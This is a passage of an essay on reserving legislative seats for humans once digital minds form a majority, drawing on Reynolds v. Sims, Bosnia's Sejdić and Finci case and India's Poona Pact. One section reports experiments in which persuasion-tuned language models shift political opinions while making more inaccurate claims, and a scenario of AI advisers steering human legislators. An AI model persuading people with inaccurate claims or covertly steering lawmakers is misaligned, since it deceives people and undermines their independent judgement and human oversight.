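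Another argument for extra seats is that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). This would give humans extra weight on a food tax and very little on the design of data centres, so it supports a veto over listed subjects better than it supports extra seats for all purposes. The principle could also work against humans. If digital minds have much more to gain or lose than humans, as Shulman and Bostrom think possible, it would give each digital mind more power than each human.

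### The objection from equal votes

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that seats in both houses of a state legislature must be apportioned by population, because legislators represent "people, not trees or acres". Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts for sixty years, while its cities grew. The largest state senate district had 41 times as many people as the smallest, and about a quarter of the population could elect a majority in either house. Alabama had cited the US Senate as a model, but the Court replied that the Senate came from a bargain among states that had been sovereign, whereas counties had never been sovereign.

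Alabama's rural voters were the majority when the districts were drawn, and they kept their power after becoming a minority. Humans would be doing the same if they kept a disproportionate share of seats after digital minds outnumbered them. Their best reply is that digital minds can be copied to win an election, whereas nobody could manufacture a million residents of Birmingham. This is persuasive against a firm that makes copies just before polling day, but much less so against a digital population that grew slowly and disagrees about politics. Those citizens would have the same complaint as Alabama's city dwellers, that their votes count for less.

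Humans might also argue that digital minds accepted the terms in exchange for the vote. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence on the same day as *Reynolds*, in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado*. Voters in every Colorado county had approved an unequally apportioned state senate, but the Court struck it down because a majority cannot take away an individual's right to an equal vote.

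Germany's Constitutional Court was more accommodating in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which amended the EU's rules. It found that seats in the European Parliament are distributed too unequally for the Parliament to represent a single European people. It still let Germany ratify the treaty because the EU is a union of states whose own parliaments provide most of its democratic legitimacy. The court said that if the EU became a federal state, its main assembly would have to give citizens' votes equal weight, and that federations normally tolerate unequal representation only in a second chamber.

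This reasoning favours a human chamber alongside an equally elected house over reserved seats in a single assembly. The support is only partial, because every German citizen lives in a state represented in the Bundesrat, while digital citizens would have no representation in a human-only chamber.

Some designs are meant to combine unequal seats with equal votes. The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) proposes "proportional completion", which adds seats to match each party's total to its share of all votes. Small countries keep their seats, but a vote for a party counts equally wherever the voter lives. This works if parties draw support from every country. If humans and digital minds supported separate parties, the added seats would cancel the advantage of the human guarantee. For example, if humans started with 30 seats and digital minds with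 70, a digital party with 90 per cent of the vote would receive another 200, leaving humans with 30 of 300.

### Ranking citizens by kind

A Californian who moves to Wyoming gets a vote that counts for more, but a digital mind can't move into a human body. Its vote would count for less for as long as it lived, because it was a digital mind. This makes Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with racial supremacy hard to dismiss, and an official assurance that everyone has equal moral worth might not satisfy those whose votes count for less.

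The best reply is to tie the rule to copying instead of humanity. A constitution could guarantee a minimum share of seats to any group whose numbers can't grow quickly. Humans would qualify, and so would a community of digital minds that had permanently given up copying itself. If humans refused to extend the guarantee to such a community, the refusal would be hard to explain except as a preference for their own kind. But extending it would bring back the problem of many small groups dividing the base.

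The federal precedents are also weak because small states received extra seats mainly because they were already states and could refuse to join. That is also why the US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate so strongly. Humans might have similar bargaining power at the start, since digital minds would be joining a country that humans already ran, but humans would not be a separate state with an army and a tax system to fall back on.

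Small territories are also seldom persistent minorities. Senators from Wyoming and Vermont usually vote on opposite sides. *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states* (Müller, 2026) reports that small countries are not regularly outvoted in the EU's Council of Ministers. Hungary, Spain and Germany are among the countries that lose most often. Müller cautions that ministers usually vote only after they have found a majority, so the record may hide some defeats. Even so, extra seats for territories have worked among groups whose alliances shift, and humans would need such seats most if alliances became fixed.

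There are precedents based on kind. Croats have a third of the seats in Bosnia's House of Peoples, though they were about 15 per cent of the population at the 2013 census. Slovenia reserves two of the 90 seats in its National Assembly for its Italian and Hungarian minorities, who made up less than half a per cent of the population in 2002. India also reserves seats for disadvantaged castes, but roughly in proportion to their numbers. The precedents closest in scale to thirty seats for 1 per cent of the population come mostly from colonial and settler states, where the favoured group wrote the rules or bargained for them while it still held power.

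## Who would count as human?

A human-only chamber needs a legal definition of a human. Today a birth certificate is enough, because everyone who has one also has a human body, a living brain and a single unbroken life. Uploading and brain replacement would separate these things, and the constitution would have to say which of them matters. It could choose among four tests:

- Species: the candidate is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*.
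- Human birth: a human mother gave birth to the candidate's body.
- Living brain: the candidate's mind runs on a living human brain.
- Continuity: the candidate is the same person as someone the state once registered as human.

### Six candidates

Suppose Ana, the woman in the vote-sharing example, wants to sit in the human chamber. The table shows whether she, her uploads and a gene-edited neighbour would qualify.

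| Candidate | Species | Human birth | Living brain | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's upload, if scanning destroyed her brain | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Ana's upload, if Ana is still alive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes, and so does Ana |
| Ten copies of the upload | Fail | Fail | Fail | All ten pass |
| Ana, after surgeons replace her brain part by part | Passes | Passes | Fails at some point | Passes |
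| Ana, with a brain implant linked to an AI | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A gene-edited neighbour | Passes, unless the edits are extensive | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The continuity test favors uploads the most. Bostrom and Shulman think that a human can survive as an emulation, much as a patient survives a coma. On that view, an upload who loses her eligibility loses it for changing her body. But the test can't single out one person when someone has been copied. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person can be psychologically continuous with several later people but identical to at most one of them. If ten copies of Ana's upload all pass, they could fill ten of thirty human seats. The law could let only one of them sit at a time, but it would still need a rule for choosing between them and Ana.

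Continuity also depends on how faithful a copy must be. *3. Uploading* allows that an upload might be a language model trained on humans in general and then tuned to imitate one person closely, rather than a reproduction of a brain. A company with enough of Ana's emails and recordings could then create an "Ana" without her consent and offer it to the chamber.

The species and birth tests exclude uploads, but they depend only on the body. If surgeons replace Ana's neurons with electronic parts over ten years, she still has a human body and a human mother, so she passes both tests even though her brain may work exactly like her upload's. A digital party could also create eligible candidates by having thirty children born, waiting until they were adults, and replacing their brains with computers running its own members, though this would be slow and monstrous.

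A living-brain test would stop that scheme, but it would need a threshold for how much living brain is enough. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no particular one makes the difference between a human and a machine. Any threshold would therefore be arbitrary, like the eighteenth birthday in existing law, but harder to check because officials would have to scan candidates' brains. A stroke patient might also lose eligibility for a seat by accepting a brain prosthesis. The law would have to define "brain" too, since researchers already grow human neurons on chips, and a digital mind could attach a dish of them to its hardware.

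Gene-edited people are easier to classify. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and nobody seriously doubts that they are human. Much larger changes could make the species test hard to apply, because biologists don't agree on when a lineage becomes a new species. The birth test would then work better, although it would need to cover children from artificial wombs.

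Each test also creates incentives. A continuity test rewards people who upload early and keep copies running, and after a few centuries the human chamber might contain nobody with a biological body. The species and birth tests make human bodies politically valuable. A living-brain test rewards people who refuse replacement parts.

The purpose of the guarantee favours a test that requires both human birth and a living brain. Humans need protection from a digital majority partly because they need food, air and an income, which digital minds can do without, and partly because they can't copy themselves to win an election. Neither reason applies to someone who has been uploaded. Members could stay eligible until most of their brain's activity had moved to hardware.

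Uploads could object that this ranks people by what they are made of. Bostrom and Shulman, who would give such uploads equal moral status, still accept that easier copying may justify different rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find identical treatment of natural and artificial persons hard to justify, because the two differ in what makes them the same person over time and in what they need to continue existing. These arguments support placing uploads in a separate legal category better than they support giving them a lower rank.

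### How three countries decide

New Zealand has separate parliamentary seats for its indigenous Māori and uses both descent and self-identification to decide who counts as Māori. Its Electoral Act 1993 defines a Māori as "a person of the Māori race of New Zealand" and includes any descendant of such a person. Earlier law used fractions of ancestry, which officials had no good way to measure. Now voters declare their descent on the enrolment form and choose which roll to join.

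A rule that counts anyone with a human ancestor as human has no natural stopping point. That is harmless among people who have children at the usual rate. But if the law treated an upload as a person's descendant, it would have to treat the upload's copies the same way, and reserved seats would not protect humans from being outvoted by copies.

Lebanon relies on a state register instead. The state recognises eighteen religious sects, and a child normally takes the father's. The 128 seats in parliament are divided among eleven groups, with one seat for small Christian minorities, and candidates must belong to the group their seat is reserved for. Since 2009 citizens have been able to remove their sect from the register. Those who do may struggle to stand for parliament, because no seat exists for people without a sect.

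Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly choose their own label. In 2001, Alliance members temporarily switched to the unionist label. Parliament tightened the rules in 2006, and members can now change their label between elections only if they change their party membership.

Self-declaration spares people an official examination of their identity, but it works best when there is little to gain by lying, and a digital party might win thirty seats by having its candidates falsely declare themselves human. A register is harder to cheat, provided the people who keep it are honest. Since a digital majority would probably control the civil service, the human chamber would be wise to keep its own register, with doctors reporting births to it directly.

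### Sejdić and Finci

Bosnia's constitution reserves seats in the House of Peoples and the three-member presidency for its "constituent peoples", Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Citizens who fit none of these groups are classed as "Others", who can still vote and sit in the House of Representatives. They include minorities such as Roma and Jews, as well as people who decline a label, perhaps because their parents came from different groups. Others made up 2.73 per cent of the population at the 2013 census, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022).

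Dervo Sejdić, a Roma representative, and Jakob Finci, a Jewish public official, challenged this in 2006. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) explains that Bosnians decide their own ethnicity. The law doesn't require a particular language or religion, or acceptance by the group. Either man could in principle have become eligible by declaring himself a Bosniak, but neither wished to, and a candidate who declares no ethnicity gives up the right to hold these posts.

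Bosnia's government argued that the rules had ended a terrible war and that the country wasn't ready for simple majority rule. It also pointed out that Others could stand for the lower house. The Court accepted that the rules were originally meant to restore peace, which had needed the consent of all three peoples. But it found the continued exclusion disproportionate because Bosnia had become more stable, had promised to change its electoral law when it joined the Council of Europe, and could share power in ways that didn't shut Others out completely. The judges found discrimination in the rules for the House of Peoples by 14 votes to 3 and in those for the presidency by 16 to 1.

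The ruling bears directly on a human-only chamber. Bosnia lost with much the same argument about its lower house that the chamber's defenders would make, that digital citizens have the open house. Humans would have a stronger argument based on the Court's acceptance that a state may treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities". A summary of a later judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023), describes the constituent peoples as privileged rather than as an endangered minority. Humans outnumbered nine to one might be able to show that they were endangered, but when digital minds first got the vote, humans would look much like the constituent peoples.

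Bosnia has still not carried out the 2009 judgment. In 2010 its Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that relied on it, according to a judgment reproduced by Lexploria. The Strasbourg court repeated its position in four more cases between 2014 and 2020. One concerned Ilijaz Pilav, who belonged to a listed group, the Bosniaks, but was ineligible for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska, which can elect only a Serb to it.

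Slaven Kovačević then complained as a voter, because the rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred. He won in 2023, but the Court's Grand Chamber threw out the case in June 2025. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, explains that the Grand Chamber found Kovačević had insulted the Court's president and concealed that he had declared himself a Croat. It also held that he was attacking the electoral system in general and was not himself a victim. The Bosnian judge dissented, calling this a "strategic retreat" that stopped voters, as opposed to would-be candidates, from bringing such complaints.

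Candidates can still win in court. In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases in favour of Zlatan Begić, the Tuzla law professor who counted Bosnia's blocked laws. He is also a member of Bosnia's House of Representatives and declares no affiliation with a constituent people. When his supporters nominated him to help chair the House in 2022, it didn't vote on his candidacy, according to Law and Pluralism's *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). The other case, *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026), concerned the presidency of the Federation. A candidate for that office needs nominations from eleven delegates of one constituent people. The Others also have eleven delegates in the Federation's upper house, but these can't nominate anybody. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had found the exclusion discriminatory in 2015 and again in 2025, with no result.

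Finci was still ineligible at the October 2026 general election. An estimated 100,000 or more Bosnians are in the same position, according to *Izraelski Haaretz uoči izbora u BiH* (2026), Oslobođenje's report on his interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

Reserved seats may not be enough to protect a minority from discrimination. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* argues that Others face discrimination in practice even in regional institutions that reserve places for them. In July 2026 the country's council of national minorities asked for guaranteed seats and a clear definition of who counts as an "Other", according to Federalna's *Vijeće nacionalnih manjina BiH* (2026).

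Self-declaration has also failed to keep opportunists out. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that five politicians left a party and "became Croats overnight" to help that party and its allies take power. Bosnia's rules therefore admit candidates who misrepresent their identity while excluding Finci, who is honest about his.

A legislature with 30 seats for humans and 70 for digital minds could create its own "Others", citizens who can't stand for either kind of seat. A person with a human body might have too little living brain tissue to qualify for the human seats, while digital parties might refuse to accept them because of that body. Those who benefit from such a rule are seldom quick to change it, so the original constitution should let every citizen stand for at least one kind of seat. The simplest way is to define only who can stand for the human seats and open all the others to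 everyone.

### Human members who rely on AI

Ana's implant passes all four tests because none of them checks whether she or the implant does the thinking. A phone could cause the same problem. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems that can't yet stand for office instead advise human politicians, who all but promise to rubber-stamp their advice. The paper presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast, but parts of it have started.

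Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Critics replied that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Earlier that year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. He had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

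AI has also written law. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. ChatGPT added a thirty-day deadline for replacing the meters, which he hadn't asked for. The council passed the result unanimously. Rosário revealed its origin only after it took effect, and told the Associated Press that the council would not have voted on it if it had known. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to draft and amend laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster.

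Voters have shown less interest in AI candidates. In 2024 the British businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" and promised to follow policies that voters developed with a chatbot. He got 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot called VIC make his decisions in office, and got 327. Albania's Diella and the Emirati cabinet's advisory system took up their roles without an election.

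These cases show that a legislator can hand over much of the work without colleagues noticing, though none shows an AI controlling a politician. The tools available by late 2026 are far more capable than those Rosário used. If the digital majority or its allies made the tools that human members relied on, the human chamber could be human in name only.

### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiments suggest that conversations with AI can change political opinions by a modest but useful amount. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who talked to a persuasive model with a control group. A set-up tuned for maximum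 persuasion moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. For two versions of GPT, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Specialised training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but models that became more persuasive this way also tended to become less accurate. In the set-up tuned for maximum persuasion, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent without that tuning.

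*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, found that talking to a model also changed opinions about candidates. The study randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a pro-Harris model moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump model moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

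A smaller study comes closer to a legislator's work. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Americans to divide a city's budget among four departments with the help of a chatbot. Some chatbots had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. People who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their own party's.

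Legislators are probably harder to persuade than paid survey participants. They have taken public positions, they answer to parties and voters, and they hear opposing arguments. But a member might consult the same assistant every day for ten years, whereas most of these conversations lasted a few minutes.

The greater danger is that a shared assistant would change many members' minds at once. Suppose all thirty human members oppose a bill, and a persuasive AI has a 10 per cent chance of changing each one's mind. The bill needs sixteen of them to switch to gain a human majority. If the chances are independent, about three switch, and the probability that at least sixteen do is less than one in 200 million. If all thirty rely on one assistant and switch together or not at all, the probability is one in ten. Using several suppliers would help only if their models made different mistakes, which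 Kohli's experiment gives reason to doubt.

### Could rules keep human members independent?

The mildest rule would make members disclose their use of AI, as many already disclose gifts. This would be hard to enforce. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI-written text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and nobody in Porto Alegre suspected that Rosário had used AI until he said so. Disclosure might not weaken the AI's influence either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on four policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and telling people that an AI wrote them made no significant difference. Voters and journalists would still learn from disclosure which company's product a member depended on.

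A ban on AI tools could be enforced in the chamber, where officials can collect phones, but not in members' homes. It would also put humans at a severe disadvantage. If the open house sent the human chamber a hundred bills of 50,000 words each, a member reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 42 working days to finish them. Thirty members could divide the pages and finish in a day and a half, but each would have read only a thirtieth of the text. Their digital opponents could read all of it in a morning. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 over data security but began introducing it the following year, which suggests that a ban would not last long even without digital opponents.

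The chamber could instead control which tools members use. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "guardian" AIs could help people assess the arguments of other AIs, and that AI could improve its users' judgement as glasses improve eyesight. A human chamber could commission its own assistants, publish how they work and test them regularly with bills that contain known traps. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that even an honest AI would be hard for humans to verify. Most members would have to trust the few experts who had examined it.

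Independent human staff could supply some of those experts. They would need secure funding, because a digital majority that controlled the budget could dismiss them. The US Congress closed its respected Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Staff would probably use AI too, so they would be most useful for checking samples of its work and interviewing people a bill would affect.

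Guaranteed time is the easiest rule to enforce, because anyone can count days. The constitution could give the human chamber sixty days for each bill and limit the number of words it had to consider at once, so that the open house couldn't overwhelm it with paperwork. Members could then read the most important bills themselves, question witnesses without a machine in the room, and vote before asking an assistant for its opinion. Digital members would find sixty days very slow, and in an emergency that might be too long. A shorter limit for emergencies would need the human chamber's consent, because the majority would otherwise soon declare emergencies routinely to shorten the review.

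## Who should elect the human members?

A constitution that reserves seats for humans must also specify who can vote to fill them. All citizens could vote, in what Indians call a joint electorate, or only humans could, on a separate roll. In a joint electorate, the reserved seats would still go to humans, but digital voters could choose the humans they found easiest to work with.

### Nine digital voters for every human

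Suppose the hundred-seat country is divided into thirty districts, each electing one human member. A district has 3.3 million human voters and 30 million digital ones. One candidate is independent, and the other will vote however the digital parties want. If 90 per cent of humans choose the independent, she leads by 3 million votes to 333,000. Her rival can overtake her with about 2.7 million digital votes, or 9 per cent of the district's digital voters, even if the rest abstain.

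With r digital voters for every human, and a share x of humans supporting the compliant candidate, the lead that candidate needs among digital voters, as a share of all of them, is

(1 − 2x) / r.

If x is 10 per cent, this is 9 per cent when r = 9 and only 0.8 per cent when r = 100.

The digital parties would need to find only thirty compliant people among 100 million humans. Those thirty would also control any veto held by the human members, so requiring a concurrent majority would not protect humans.

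With a separate roll of human voters, the compliant candidate would lose by nine to one, whatever digital voters wanted. But officials would have to check that every voter was human, as well as every candidate. They could feasibly scan the brains of thirty members, but perhaps not those of 100 million voters.

### Ambedkar, Gandhi and the Poona Pact

Indians argued about this choice for three decades. B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer, came from one of the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable, which Indian law now calls the Scheduled Castes. Many of their members call themselves Dalits. In 1919 Ambedkar told a British committee that only untouchables could represent untouchables. In 1928, as Vundru recounts, he said he would accept reserved seats if every adult could vote, but otherwise wanted separate electorates.

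British India already had separate electorates for Muslims. According to *Social Justice through Inclusion* (Jensenius 2017), Mohandas Gandhi grudgingly accepted them for Muslims, Sikhs, Christians and Anglo-Indians, but threatened to fast to death if the untouchables got them too. He thought voting separately would cut the untouchables off from other Hindus.

In August 1932 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, granted the untouchables separate electorates for twenty years, along with a vote in the general seats. Gandhi, who was in prison in Pune, began his fast. The government would change its decision only if Ambedkar agreed, so he came under intense pressure to save Gandhi's life. On 24 September he signed the Poona Pact. His community got 148 seats in the provincial assemblies, about twice as many as MacDonald had offered, but in joint electorates.

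Under the Poona Pact's safeguard, Scheduled Caste voters would first choose four candidates for each seat in a primary, and the whole electorate would then choose among the four. Ambedkar had wanted a panel of two. Biswas (2023) explains in *The Poona Pact, Indian National Congress and the descriptive and substantive representation* that Ambedkar expected the fourth candidate on a panel to be the least committed defender of Dalit interests and therefore the one caste Hindus liked best.

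The arithmetic supports Ambedkar. If each person has one vote, any candidate with more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes is sure of a place on a panel of k. Just over a fifth of the vote is enough for a panel of four, and just over a third for a panel of two. In a human primary with a panel of four, a candidate with 21 per cent of the human vote could reach the final and win it with the votes of digital minds.

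### Did the majority capture the seats?

The primaries had little effect in the first elections under the Pact, in 1936–37. There were by then 151 reserved seats, but only 31 had a primary, because the others attracted no more than four candidates. The Indian National Congress, Gandhi's party, drew most of its support from caste Hindus and won 78 of the 151 seats.

Biswas nevertheless defends the Pact. Reserved seats were in constituencies with two or more members, where voters had several votes and could give them all to one candidate. Caste Hindus mostly gave theirs to caste Hindu candidates, and Biswas calculates that 110 Dalit candidates won without any caste Hindu votes. That number would be hard to establish exactly if ballots were secret, but the explanation is plausible. Digital voters might also be too busy with their own contests to interfere in human ones. But a majority of nine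 to one can spare a few votes, and copies of one mind might find it easy to agree on which of them should vote in the human contests.

Ambedkar thought the next elections proved him right. In *Memorandum Submitted to the Cabinet Mission* (1946), he called the reserved seats "rotten boroughs" for the Scheduled Castes and "pocket boroughs" for caste Hindus, after the old British constituencies that a patron could control. According to his *A Critique of the Proposals of the Cabinet Mission*, Congress got 28 per cent of the votes in the primaries of December 1945, which were held for forty seats and in which only the Scheduled Castes voted. Yet it swept the reserved seats in the final round, winning 28 of 30 in Bengal.

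In the same figures, Ambedkar's own party, the Scheduled Castes Federation, got about 25 per cent, less than the 33 per cent that went to independents. He claimed the whole non-Congress vote for the Federation, arguing that the independents would have joined it if Hindu votes hadn't tempted them away. Congress didn't fully control its members either. By his account, six of the Congress members from Bengal defied their party that year to elect him to the assembly that would write India's constitution.

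Ambedkar chaired that assembly's drafting committee and asked again for separate electorates, without success. One of his supporters, S. Nagappa, proposed a compromise in 1947 under which the winner of a reserved seat would need at least 35 per cent of the Scheduled Caste vote. Nagappa said that people in his community dismissed members like him as "show-boys of the caste Hindus". He withdrew the proposal before a vote.

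Nagappa's rule could be adapted for human seats by requiring the winner to have at least 35 per cent of the human vote. At most two candidates can reach that threshold, so digital voters could at most choose between two people with substantial human support. If the threshold were above 50 per cent, only one candidate could meet it, and the digital votes would make no difference. The law would also need to provide for a run-off among human voters when nobody qualified, or digital parties could keep seats empty by paying extra candidates to split the human vote.

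### Seats that expire every ten years

India's constitution of 1950 reserved seats in the lower house and the state assemblies for the Scheduled Castes and for the Scheduled Tribes, which are officially listed tribal peoples. Only members of the group a seat is reserved for can stand, but all voters in the constituency can vote. Of the lower house's 543 seats, 84 are now reserved for the Scheduled Castes and 47 for the Scheduled Tribes.

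The drafters meant the seats to last ten years. Parliament has renewed them every decade, most recently in 2019, and they now run until January 2030. Jensenius shows how routine renewal has become by noting that ministers in 1959 and 2009 argued, in nearly the same words, that the original reasons "have not ceased to exist".

Joint electorates may be one reason renewal is so easy. The large parties can win reserved seats with their own candidates, so they lose little by keeping the seats. A digital majority might likewise keep renewing human seats for centuries because it controlled the members who held them.

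The Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed European and Indian descent, lost their seats. The president had been able to nominate two of them to the lower house, and a state governor could nominate one to the state's assembly. Parliament left these seats out of the 2019 renewal, so they lapsed in January 2020 without anyone having to abolish them. The government cited a census count of 296 Anglo-Indians, which the community's leaders said was absurdly low.

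### What India's reserved seats achieve

Researchers disagree about whether these seats bring material benefits. Pande (2002) reaches the most positive conclusion in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, a study of 16 states from 1960 to 1992. A group's number of reserved seats depends on its share of the population, but it changes only at the first election after a new census. This delay let Pande separate the effect of having more legislators from the effect of having more voters.

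When the Scheduled Caste share of legislators rose by one percentage point, the share of state government jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups rose by about half a point, but spending on welfare programmes for the Scheduled Castes didn't change. When the Scheduled Tribe share of legislators rose by one point, the share of the budget spent on tribal welfare rose by about one point. Both groups' gains seem to have come partly at the expense of general programmes, since education's share of spending fell by almost 0.4 points in each case.

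*Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (Dunning and Nilekani, 2013) studied village councils in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. The council presidency rotates between reserved and open, and for some pairs of villages the order is close to random. Reserving the presidency had weak effects at best. Kopas, in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, reports figures from the study showing that people from disadvantaged castes and tribes were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a job or benefit from the council when the presidency was reserved, a difference well within the margin of error. Belonging to the president's party seemed to matter more. In an experiment with speeches by invented candidates, villagers deciding how to vote also gave more weight to a candidate's party than to whether they shared the candidate's caste.

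Jensenius compared reserved state constituencies with similar unreserved ones, using data on more than 3,100 constituencies in 15 Indian states. She found that thirty years of reservation, from 1971 to 2001, had made no detectable difference to literacy, employment or village amenities, either for the Scheduled Castes or for everyone else. In Ideas for India's *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes*, she draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain that Scheduled Caste legislators have little reason to work especially for their own castes, because they need their party to nominate them again and need votes from other castes.

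These results conflict less than they seem to. A state law that reserves government jobs helps Scheduled Caste people in every constituency, so its effect would show up in Pande's comparison of states but not in Jensenius's comparison of constituencies within states. A village president can't pass such a law and has only local benefits to hand out.

The mix of voters may also explain part of the difference between the two groups in Pande's results. The Scheduled Castes are a minority in every constituency reserved for them, while the Scheduled Tribes are a majority in about half of theirs, so tribal legislators can more often win by pleasing their own group. Pande offers another explanation, that tribal people gain more from local welfare projects because they live close together, while the Scheduled Castes gain more from job quotas because they are better educated and more scattered. None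 of the three studies compares joint electorates with separate ones, so they don't show what Ambedkar's system would have achieved.

The seats have had other benefits. Jensenius found that they created a new Scheduled Caste political elite and seem to have made open discrimination less acceptable. In *Quotas*, an article from the Norwegian institute NUPI, she distinguishes quotas that encourage members to speak for their group from quotas that, like India's, integrate the group into ordinary politics. Integration would help humans if digital minds merely looked down on them, but much less if digital minds wanted humans' land and electricity.

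### The Croat seat in Bosnia's presidency

In Bosnia, the dispute over capture concerns the Croat seat in the presidency. Voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb member. Voters in the Federation elect the Bosniak and Croat members, and each voter may choose to vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat seat, whatever their ethnicity. The Federation had about three Bosniaks for every Croat at the 2013 census.

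Željko Komšić, a Croat who campaigns for a state of equal citizens rather than of three peoples, won the Croat seat in 2006, 2010, 2018 and 2022. In 2018 he beat Dragan Čović, leader of the main Croat party, HDZ BiH, by about 225,000 votes to 155,000. He did well in mostly Bosniak towns and very badly in the Croat heartland of western Herzegovina. HDZ BiH says that Bosniaks chose the Croats' representative. Komšić's defenders reply that the constitution requires the member to be a Croat but not to be chosen by Croats, and that HDZ BiH has no right to speak for every Croat. Both sides describe the rule accurately, so its exact wording is important.

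Komšić couldn't stand in October 2026 because he had served two terms in a row. Darijana Filipović of HDZ BiH won the seat. With 94 per cent of the votes counted, she had 107,242, about 37,000 more than her nearest rival (Dnevnik.ba, *Bećirović i Cvijanović "obranili" pozicije, Filipović nova članica Predsjedništva BiH*, 2026). The headline of Jerković's article in *Bosna i Hercegovina nakon izbora* (2026) was that Croats had finally chosen.

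Her victory seems less secure in light of the numbers. Filipović won with far fewer votes than the roughly 180,000 her party's losing candidate received in 2022. Turnout fell to 42 per cent, and Bosniak voters had a close race of their own. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bosna Hersek'te Becirovic, Filipovic ve Cvijanovic seçim zaferini ilan etti* (2026) reported an early count of 38, 34 and 26 per cent for the top three candidates in that race. A Bosniak who took the Croat ballot could not have voted in it. The rule hasn't changed, so Bosniak voters could decide the Croat seat again in 2030.

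Humans would be more exposed than Bosnia's Croats to having outsiders choose their representatives. A candidate supported by a tenth of Croats needs a lead among Bosniaks equal to about a quarter of the Bosniak electorate. In the human example, the candidate needs a lead equal to only 9 per cent of digital voters. Making digital voters give up their vote in another contest to vote for the human members would discourage some of them, but this would be a weak defence because the parties would need so few.

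### The case against a separate roll

A separate roll protects members' independence by removing any reason to appeal to the other group. In 1918, two British officials, Edwin Montagu and Lord Chelmsford, criticized this effect in India's Muslim electorates. They wrote that the system gave neither side a reason to compromise and that a protected minority might settle into "a feeling of satisfied security". In 1947, the committee that advised India's constitutional assembly blamed separate electorates for sharpening communal differences to a dangerous extent. That claim is hard to test because the British granted separate electorates where the communities already distrusted each other.

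If only humans could vote for the human members, a candidate who promised to block every bill from the digital members might beat one who promised to bargain, because the digital minds harmed by the deadlock would have no vote in that election. Ambedkar saw a related problem with separate electorates, which he regarded as a temporary measure for extreme cases because members elected by only one group still make laws for everyone.

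A joint electorate rewards moderation, but its results don't show whether a human member won digital votes by negotiating well or by conceding everything. That difference may not matter much if the two groups are on good terms, but it matters more than anything else about the seats if the digital majority is hostile. A separate roll is therefore the safer choice if the guarantee is meant to survive hostility.

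Humans could recover some of the lost moderation by also voting in the open contests, as the untouchables would have done under MacDonald's plan. As a tenth of the electorate, they might decide which of two digital parties won, so both parties would have a reason to court them. But this second vote would also increase inequality. If the seventy open seats were filled proportionally and humans voted only for humans, they would win about seven of those seats in addition to their thirty reserved seats.

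### Drawing members by lot

A lottery would replace the election. Officials would draw thirty names from the register of adult humans, and neither digital voters nor the parties that paid for campaigns would influence the draw. Ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 by lottery.

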